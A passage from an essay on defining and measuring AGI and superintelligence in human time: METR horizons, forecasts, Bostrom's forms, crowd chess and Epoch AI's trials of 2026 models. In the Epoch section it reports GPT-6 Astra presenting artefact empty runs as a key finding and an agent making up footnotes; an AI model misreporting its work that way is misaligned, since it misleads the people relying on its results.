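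One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed a different measure of difficulty, the calendar time a large team would need. The two measures have been nearly the same so far, because a team is hardly faster than one person at tasks of up to about 20 hours. The measures may diverge quickly for longer tasks. If a team could finish a 2,000-hour solo project in four weeks, or 160 working hours, a system with a 40-hour horizon would be two doublings away from it instead of 5.6. Horizons measured in solo time would then seem to rise sharply.

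It is unclear how METR's rule applies to such a project. Nobody could split it trivially, so it seems to qualify as a 2,000-hour task, but a good manager could split it with some effort. Much year-long work is like this, so an AI system's horizon may depend heavily on how many such projects the testers include.

### Copies, speed and computing budget

Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, each working ten times as fast as a person. If the copies work the same 2,000 hours a year as a person, they do 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 nominal human-years of work annually. If they run day and night, for all 8,760 hours, the total is 43,800.

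Neither number indicates which tasks the copies can do. A pocket calculator can do in a second a multiplication that takes a person a minute on paper. A thousand calculators in use throughout the working year would therefore supply 60,000 nominal human-years of arithmetic, six times as much as the data centre, but they could not do other work, such as writing an email.

Copies also add less than the same number of people would, because they share the same weaknesses. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and running 1,000 copies would not help with those. A thousand different programmers would be much more likely to include someone who knew what to do.

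Definitions that count copies therefore have to specify ability separately. An example is the "superhuman coder" of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes it as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the best engineer needs. The tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

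A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 such agents, which would do as much coding in a year as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. This total is more informative than the data centre's 10,000, but only because the definition already specifies what each agent can do. The 180,000 years are still only years of coding, and much of that capacity will be wasted if the company's researchers can't think of enough good experiments or its computers can't run them.

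The forecast also shows how unstable the conversion into human time is. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was six months on real work, timed with the best people under strong incentives. It was ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, timed in METR's way. Both estimates describe the same ability, so one year of the first kind of human time corresponds to about 20 years of the second. Jurkovic's central estimate was only a month and a half. Both forecasters also gave very wide ranges, from one month to 1,200 years for Lifland and from 16 hours to two working years for Jurkovic. The top of Lifland's range is a point on an extrapolated curve, since nobody could time a person on a task that long.

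Prices don't give a stable rate either. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than people on the typical METR task in early 2025, but perhaps only five to ten times cheaper on average. A budget that bought 30 human-years of one kind of work might have bought only five human-years of another.

In December 2025 the group built its new model around a simpler milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI (AI Futures, 2025). The definition has no multipliers, and people applying it need to judge only whether the project still needs human coders.

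The best-known definition of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its developer could run millions of copies that worked separately or together, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would supply ten million nominal human-years a year. Amodei expected the physical world and the software the copies used to slow them down. Cell cultures, for example, would still take the same time to grow.

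Amodei required only that the system complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, as a capable employee would, so a country of geniuses would not need a one-year horizon. Its output over a year would depend on how well millions of week-long pieces of work fit together, which is the problem Brooks and Cotra describe.

### From a work week to a work year

METR's trend suggests that the longest horizon will reach one working year around May 2028. It was about 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂(50) ≈ 5.6). Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months, so this would take about 20 months.

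This date is close to an older forecast in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, which projected horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the pace of the previous two years continued. The author thought a slowdown more likely, because developers had recently expanded reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. METR's November figures do not show a slowdown yet.

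Changing one or two assumptions at a time gives quite different dates:

| Assumption | Doublings | Months | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | 5.6 | 20 | May 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 5.6 | 16 | January 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 5.6 | 26 | October 2028 |
| The horizon was really 17 hours | 6.8 | 25 | September 2028 |
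| Doubling every 7 months, as from 2019 to 2025 | 5.6 | 40 | December 2029 |
| 80% success, starting from 4 hours | 9.0 | 32 | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks: 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every 5 months | 9.8 | 49 | November 2030 |

Errors in the starting horizon have little effect on the forecast date. Dividing the 40-hour horizon by 2.3, the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, gives the 17 hours in the table and delays the date by only about four months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected that within a decade agents would do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. At the current rate, an error that large shifts the date by one year. The doubling time and the kind of work matter much more. The row for OpenAI's internal tasks rests on two rough data points, so its date is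 very uncertain, but it shows how much the forecast can change when a company's real tasks replace METR's.

All these dates are based on the assumption that developers can keep increasing the computing power, data and research staff they put into AI. AI Futures expects that growth in these inputs may slow as developers run into limits on chips, energy and investment, while AI that speeds up AI research may push the trend upwards.

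AI Futures also argues that the trend must eventually become steeper than an exponential. It reasons that AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, so their horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen if the doubling time stays constant. This argument works if the horizon compares AI with people, but not if it requires a fixed success rate. A system could be better than any human team at century-long projects and still fail at most of them, so its 50% horizon would be finite. AI Futures acknowledges that the argument depends on how one interprets horizons.

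The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, although Fithian found this to be false for METR's shorter tasks. Nobody knows how the difficulty changes between a week and a year, because nobody has timed people on year-long test tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that the difficulty of such tasks is unclear. Extending METR's curve to months doesn't show what a month-long METR task would consist of or how many people could complete it.

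An agent's time horizon may depend heavily on how precisely the task is specified. By early 2026, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game to another system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra concluded that the horizon for extremely well-specified software tasks was already above 100 hours, when METR's estimate for its own tasks was about 12 hours. A compiler suits an agent well because the agent can immediately test it on existing programs. A one-year horizon could arrive well before 2028 if most year-long projects had such tests, but startups and new research programmes rarely do.

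### What a year-long test would cost

Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. At the same rate, one attempt at a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000. A METR researcher commenting under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* said that METR had spent a little over $150,000 timing people for its entire original set of tasks. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced people, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

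METR has usually had about four people attempt each task. Doing the same for a year-long task would cost $400,000. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the same number of year-long tasks would cost $12.4 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and grading the results.

The cost could be far higher if most people gave up. Extending the success curve for METR's contractors to 2,000 hours gives them a 1.5% chance of finishing, so about 65 people would have to start for one to succeed. If all of them stayed for the full year, one successful attempt would cost $6.5 million. This estimate is probably much too pessimistic, because people with a salary and a manager persist longer than contractors do, but no one has the data to make a better one.

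A year-long baseline also takes a year to collect. At the current rate, horizons would grow tenfold in that time, and participants would be using different software by the end. Testers would also have to decide how much help to allow. Employees on year-long projects receive feedback and revised instructions from their managers, which METR's tasks don't include. A person or an AI system that fails without a manager might succeed with one.

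Using past projects would be cheaper. Companies have time sheets for work that took a year, and testers could give an AI system the original brief, as the Remote Labor Index does with smaller jobs. But developers may have trained the system on the finished product, and time sheets omit the help that employees got from colleagues. Expert estimates are cheaper still. An error of a factor of four moves a forecast by two doublings, or about seven months, which is tolerable. Deciding whether the AI system had done a year's work to the required standard would be more expensive than estimating how long the work takes people.

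### People who work with AI

The amount of work a human-year represents is changing as people use AI at work. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contribute code faster and run more experiments than they did at the start of 2026. Such a researcher gets more done in a year than in 2023, so 100 human-years is now enough for a larger project.

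This affects horizons too. If a task takes a programmer 40 hours alone and 10 hours with an AI assistant, it counts as a 40-hour or a 10-hour task depending on whether the testers timed people without or with the assistant. Suppose that over two years, horizons in unassisted time double every 3.6 months, or 6.7 times in total, while assistants become good enough to make people four times as fast. In assisted time, the horizon doubles only 4.7 times, or about once every five months. The AI systems improved by the same amount in both cases, but their progress looks slower in assisted time because the people they are compared with also got faster.

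Letting people use the newest AI assistants would eventually make the measure useless. Once an AI system can do a 40-hour task on its own, a person using it needs perhaps half an hour to explain the task and check the result, so the task becomes a half-hour task. The same would happen to every other task that AI learned to do, so a system that could do a year's work unaided might still have a horizon of only a few hours in assisted time. METR is already studying how people would work with more capable systems, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a research note on a simulation of working with models that can do 200-hour tasks.

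Testers can keep the unit stable by fixing a date, for example by defining a human-year as a year's work by a professional with the tools of early 2022, before ChatGPT. This would make it possible to compare the AI systems of 2024 with those of 2028, but the unit would be a poor guide to hiring, because an employer in 2028 would be choosing between an AI system and a person who also uses AI. The unit would also become harder to measure each year. New programmers have never worked without AI, and experienced ones may be slower without it than they were in 2022, which would lengthen the measured human times and make every model's horizon look longer.

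## Definitions of superintelligence

Some definitions of superintelligence compare an AI system with the cleverest individual, while others compare it with billions of people working together. A system could therefore be a superintelligence under one definition and only an AGI under another.

### From the cleverest person to all of humanity

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any individual at every intellectual activity. The top level in *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, also compares the system with individuals but requires no particular margin. A system reaches that level if it outperforms every human at most of a wide range of tasks, so it must beat the best person at each of those tasks, who may differ from one task to the next.

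Beating every individual overall is much easier than beating the best individual at each task. Ngo draws this distinction in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* to explain one of his forecasts. He expected AI to write better business plans than any one person could, averaged over all the companies that hire the consulting firm McKinsey. No person knows every industry, so the AI could do this even though, for each company, somebody might still write a better plan.

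*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" is useful because humans can already perform some tasks perfectly. In *Superintelligent*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of noughts and crosses, at which no machine can beat a competent person. He therefore accepts either perfect play or performance better than all humans by a significant margin.

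A system that outperforms every individual may still be less capable than an organisation. For example, a system slightly better than the best engineer at every engineering task might take far longer to design an airliner than a company with 10,000 engineers. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, requires superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise. As a bare minimum, Aguirre suggests imagining many AGIs that each surpass the best expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that does essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, an ability he compares to that of many top experts combined. His full AGI is close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence.

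The most demanding comparison is with humanity as a whole. Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, for example, has to outperform everyone alive working together for a year.

Political texts also use different comparators. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, and the second standard is far higher. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, sets a much lower performance standard. It requires a superintelligence to match or exceed human performance across most domains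 or tasks, a level many people would call AGI. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods and potentially to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book's chapter on these forms, compares them to baking a cake faster,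 baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He allowed a superintelligence to consist of networked computers, so the exclusion depends on how well the parts work together, not how many there are.

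The book also distinguishes what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do eventually. A speed superintelligence could use its extra time to design a better mind, and a collective superintelligence could do the same, so each form could lead to the others. The differences between them matter most before a new system has built anything else.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) ranks the ways of improving a mind as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". Yudkowsky argues that speed is better than quantity because a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, whereas many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one. For example, a person who thought ten times as fast could do the reading of ten people, but ten ordinary people could not finish a proof ten times as fast if each step depended on the last. However, a group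 of ten may contain ten kinds of expertise, and one fast mind would match the group only if it could learn them all.

### Which forms a definition in human time can detect

Suppose a computer runs an average person's mind 10,000 times faster than a brain does, and the mind never gets tired or bored. It could finish an eight-hour task in 2.9 seconds and do two years of Hungarian study in an hour and three quarters. Yudkowsky thinks even a millionfold speed-up should be physically possible, because signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

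Ngo's original *t*-AGI does not measure this speed, because it compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. The same mind at normal speed would get the same *t* if given 10,000 times as long. Speed counts only if the machine has to meet the same deadline as the people. With a deadline of one year, the fast mind has 10,000 years of its own time to think. This is an enormous advantage in mathematics but a much smaller one in testing a drug, where the mind might have to spend 5,000 years of that time waiting for a six-month trial to end.

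Yudkowsky suggests that such waiting limits only some fields. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time, so faster thinking alone would do little for them. Many other laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which implies that researchers limit the work more than equipment does. This is reasonable evidence that researchers who needed no sleep would speed up those laboratories, but weaker evidence for a 10,000-fold speed-up, because the equipment would become the limit long before that.

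Suppose a company runs a million copies of a good engineer, each at normal speed. They supply a million human-years of work every year and could beat a very large firm at any engineering project that can be divided among many people. They would do little better than one copy on a single eight-hour debugging task, and they could not write a good legal opinion, at least until some of them had studied law. They would not meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence unless they could extend their advantage to many other fields.

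If a definition sets no deadline for the machine, the number of copies also doesn't affect whether the machine meets it, because one copy could do the work of a million copies in sequence, given a million years.

Quality is different because it concerns problems that extra time and people might not solve. It is hard to specify a problem that literally no number of average people could solve in any amount of time. Yudkowsky points out that an immortal person with an endless paper tape could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, following simple rules without understanding linear algebra. That person could, in principle, write down von Neumann's solution to any problem he could have solved. But Bostrom's 1998 paper estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. At one operation a second, a person would need between three million and three billion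 years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thinking. In practice, such a problem is therefore out of reach for anyone who does not understand it.

If a system solved a problem that no group of average people could solve in any amount of time, it would qualify as superior to them even under a definition that sets no deadline for the machine. But the definition couldn't be used to measure how superior the system is, because there are no successful human attempts to time.

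| System | Machine has unlimited time | Machine has the same deadline as people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mind at 10,000 times human speed | Same result as at normal speed | Large advantage where the work is mostly thinking |
| A million copies of a good engineer | Same result as one very patient copy | Large advantage on engineering that people can divide |
| System that solves problems beyond any number of average people | Wins against any group | Wins against any group, if it is fast enough |

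Morris and colleagues note that a superintelligence might have skills that people lack entirely, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would outperform everyone at these tasks, but their length can't be measured in human time because no person can do them.

No one knows whether intelligence can far exceed the human level in quality. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it can is that no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work. He also considers the opposing argument that people gained most of this advantage by crossing a single threshold, when they became able to share knowledge and think in abstractions. If no further threshold exists, a machine would differ from people mainly in speed, number and memory, and a definition based on human time would miss much less. Yudkowsky finds it implausible that such a young species has already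 crossed every important threshold. His argument makes further gains likely but does not show how large they would be.

### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game is a rare example of one strong mind competing against a crowd. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The team had a day for each move and played the one with the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

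Yudkowsky estimates that the voters on a typical move had about 10,000 times as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as Kasparov. The difference in working time is smaller but still large. If 5,000 people spent ten minutes on each move, the team spent about 25 human-years on the game, while Kasparov spent at most a third of a human-year.

The team nevertheless played far better than most of its members could have. Michael Nielsen attributes this to coordination in *Kasparov versus the world*. An earlier crowd had lost easily to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov. For the 1999 game, its sponsor, Microsoft, set up a discussion forum and appointed four young players as advisers. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and published a tree of possible moves and replies. This kept people from repeatedly analysing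 the same bad moves. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

Readers of Nielsen's essay disagreed about how much the crowd contributed. One argued that Kasparov was playing Krush and a few grandmasters, while thousands of others voted for the moves they recommended. The slow pace also narrowed the gap between Kasparov and his opponents, because players could consult books and move pieces on a board instead of calculating in their heads. The same reader guessed that three ordinary grandmasters working together would be favourites against Kasparov under these conditions. If so, only a few of the 50,000 participants added much to the group's strength.

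The result is also weak evidence that Kasparov was stronger than the team. He read its public forum during the game, so he knew its plans without revealing his own. Yudkowsky added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence. Both sides also had help from other strong players and from computers. Later computer analysis proved that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play, and the team made its losing mistake on the 54th.

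Other crowds have had mixed results. According to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and Magnus Carlsen beat a team from his native Norway in 2014. But in May 2025, a crowd of more than 143,000 drew with Carlsen after 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd had five coaches, yet it came within about 700 votes of losing a piece for nothing on the fifth move.

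These games show a gap in Ngo's notation, which specifies how many people the system has to beat but not how they are organised. The same crowd might lose with an open forum, draw with a private one and win if its best ten players chose the moves. "Any group" should presumably include the best-organised group, but nobody can know how well that group would do without organising it.

### Two mathematical problems

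AI has solved problems that many mathematicians failed to solve over decades. These problems look like a good test of a definition based on human time, because mathematics depends less than most fields on waiting for instruments or experiments.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably spaced square grid contains many such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement of the same number of points could have many more. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

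The other case is the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a transformation maps into itself, like the axis of a spinning globe. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a particular kind of infinite-dimensional space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space or a single point. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves by counterexample that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal model found the argument.

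The 80 years between 1946 and 2026 are calendar time, so they don't show that the unit distance conjecture was at least an 80-year task. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent on the problem. If they did as much work as two mathematicians working full time, the total would be 160 human-years. Even this figure would be a lower bound only on the time those particular people needed with the methods they used.

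A more general bound requires assuming that every human-year of work has the same small chance λ of success. The chance of no success in *H* human-years is then e^(−λ*H*), which falls to 5% when λ*H* is about 3. After 160 human-years without success, one could therefore be fairly confident that the problem takes at least 160/3, or about 53, human-years on average.

Even 53 human-years may be too high, because problems become famous partly by staying unsolved. If mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures that each take 53 human-years on average to solve, about 50 will still be open after 160 human-years of work on each. People will remember these 50, and AI companies will have the most reason to attempt them, even though they are no harder than the others.

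The chance of success also changes over time. A mathematician in 2026 starts with tools that nobody had in 1946, and so does an AI system trained on the literature. If most earlier effort went into trying to prove the conjecture, very little went into looking for a counterexample. A skilled person who started in 2026 and looked in the right place might have needed only a year. But people might never have looked there, in which case the estimate of 53 human-years would be too low. Decades of failure are good evidence that a problem is hard for the people who tried it, but they do not show how many human-years it would take to solve.

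These results don't show that the systems could beat humanity working together for a year, even at these two problems. None of the eight billion people alive in 2025 disproved Erdős's conjecture, but hardly any of them tried. If 10,000 mathematicians had worked on it for that year, they would have put in more than 60 times the assumed 160 human-years. Nobody knows whether that would have been enough. The discovery may have required a series of ideas that each depended on the one before, in which case more people would not have sped it up much.

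Solving both problems is also weak evidence of ability on most cognitive tasks. Ngo's definition requires a system to outperform people across a broad range of work, including negotiating, teaching and managing people. The unit distance conjecture and the invariant subspace problem both belong to pure mathematics, where experts or computers can check a finished proof. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not show that he would excel at surgery or diplomacy. Inferring broad ability from mathematical success is even riskier for an AI system, since its abilities may be more uneven than a person's. The companies also choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce, so two famous results do not show how often their systems fail.

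### A comparator that nobody can assemble

Nobody can test a system directly against all of humanity. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a working year for eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. The eight billion include infants and people too ill to work, and many of the rest would have to keep growing food and running hospitals. To show that a system outperforms humanity on most tasks, testers would also need a great many tasks. Humanity would have to spend a year on each task or divide its people among them, so that fewer than eight billion worked on each.

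It is also unclear whether the system has to beat humanity as it is now organised or as it could be. Yudkowsky argues that humanity combines its brainpower poorly because people communicate slowly through speech, spend many years at school learning what others already know, and mostly do work unrelated to any given scientific problem. He suggests that perfect efficiency might look like seven billion von Neumanns who could read one another's thoughts, and humanity falls far short of that. A system could easily beat humanity as it is now but lose to the same people if they were better organised.

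Observers could measure part of a weaker standard by comparing a system's output in one year with the world's output in the previous year, for example in new proofs, working drugs or useful software. This would not require hiring anyone, but it would favour a system devoted to one list of tasks, because people have never devoted themselves to such a list. The comparison would also become less clear once scientists used the system in their own work.

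A defender of Ngo's definition can reply that he introduced the (*t*,*n*) notation "to reason about superhuman performance", not as a test. A definition can support useful inferences even if nobody can check directly whether a system meets it. For example, a group of eight billion can do anything that 100 of its members can do, because the others can do nothing. A system that beats the best group of eight billion at a task therefore also beats the best group of 100 with the same deadline. The definition alone thus implies that anyone planning to control such a system should not rely on a committee of 100 experts to outthink it in a year.

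Researchers can check some of the framework's predictions on a smaller scale. Ngo expects that, for any *t*, the first systems to reach 100*t* will be far better than any human at tasks that take only time *t*. One test would be to give one-minute tasks to the first system that beats experts at 100-minute tasks. Researchers could also compare systems with teams of ten people working for a week, which would cost $20,000 per task at $50 an hour. If systems that beat individuals by a wide margin soon beat teams of ten and then of 100, the idea of a scale leading up to humanity would become more credible. The extrapolation would still be enormous, because humanity is 80 million times as large as a team of 100.

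This reply defends the definition as an aid to reasoning, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to enforce a ban. Under the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, somebody would have to judge, before a system was finished, whether it was likely to become a superintelligence. A regulator would need a measurable substitute, such as performance against teams of experts over a week, and would have to stop development well below the level it wanted to prevent.

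## What the definitions say about the AI systems of 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived." Neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so nobody could check their claims without first choosing a definition.

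### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published a reply. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's, and notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Leading systems scored below 1% in March on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard testing software, which runs every developer's model the same way, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also found that the model used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels.

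The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing the model with people, who keep their train of thought while they play, and 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with other developers' models. Either score removes some of the clearest evidence against AGI under Chollet's definition. But ARC Prize cautions that a top score doesn't prove AGI, and one kind of game can't show that a system learns *any* skill as efficiently as a person.

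GPT-6 Astra's other results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Comparing any of these scores with human performance requires testing people on the same tasks. Without such a test, it is unclear whether an office worker would score above or below 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

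The evidence also had gaps. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested GPT-6 Astra directly on several other abilities that proposed definitions include. The comparison also covers a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in response to Huang.

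Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had generated the proof, which GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified. The AGI Society points out that the abilities several systems have shown between them may not all belong to any one system. A company that pooled the best results of all its models could therefore appear to satisfy a definition that no single model meets.

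### An argument that AI already has human-level intelligence

Seven months before Huang and Brockman asserted that AGI had arrived, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that we regard people as generally intelligent even though nobody is good at everything, so general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field. They also argued that it doesn't require a mind that works like a human one. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues thought that the same kind of evidence was now good enough for language models.

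This is a fair objection to the most demanding definitions. Under the 100-point standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, many well-educated people would not count as generally intelligent. But the inference from behaviour is weaker for AI systems, because their abilities are more uneven than people's. The argument also leaves open how broad a system's abilities have to be, and most of the disagreement is about that.

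Todd, writing at about the same time, reached the opposite conclusion. The models of early 2026 were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom or running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them. Todd's evidence that models often failed at simple web navigation is now out of date, because computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher on OSWorld 2.0 than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

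Todd also considers the reply that the models already have the raw intelligence and only lack the right software around them, but answers that some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if nobody has built the software, nobody has AGI yet. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides. An adapter that leaves the model unchanged raised its score by 37 points, so the surrounding software can matter a lot, but the higher score only became evidence of ability once the adapter existed.

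### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

By early 2026, benchmarks of paid work were no longer a clear guide to employment. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and two similar benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concludes that their tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole digital job.

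Epoch AI therefore began testing models on the work of its own staff. In February the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed all three. One agent built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that, after two rounds of comments, Ho would rather have started again. The third task, copying a finished article to two websites, usually took Ho about two hours of tedious work. An agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5–10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and thought the chance would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

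Epoch AI later expanded the experiment. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

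Graders scored the results against a list of requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported on a new set of six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

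Work that scores 82% can still be unusable. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted requirements, a model with that score misses three or four of them, and somebody has to find and fix each fault. Some faults also matter far more than others. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch AI designer made a clean one.

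The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, Hong found that on research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is particularly serious in unsupervised work, because a model that can't recognise a better draft is unlikely to improve its own.

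The models may have been closer to employees than "none on any task" suggests. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. The models also worked without feedback, whereas Ho usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues on his drafts. Epoch AI's staff are specialists at a research organisation, so a model could fall short of them and still match the median skilled adult.

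The trial's strict standard probably explains much of the difference from the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators accepted Fable 5.2's work on 41.3% of projects. If the model had a 41.3% chance of meeting Epoch AI's standard on each of 11 independent tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time. Either Epoch AI's tasks are harder for AI than typical freelance projects, or its staff expect considerably more than a reasonable client does.

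In the worker ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, models in late 2025 reached a score of 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of the tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. According to MIT Sloan, success fell by only six to seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. For these text-based tasks, raising the required quality by two points could change whether AI can do most of the work, while making the tasks much longer usually would not.

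### Verdicts for late 2026

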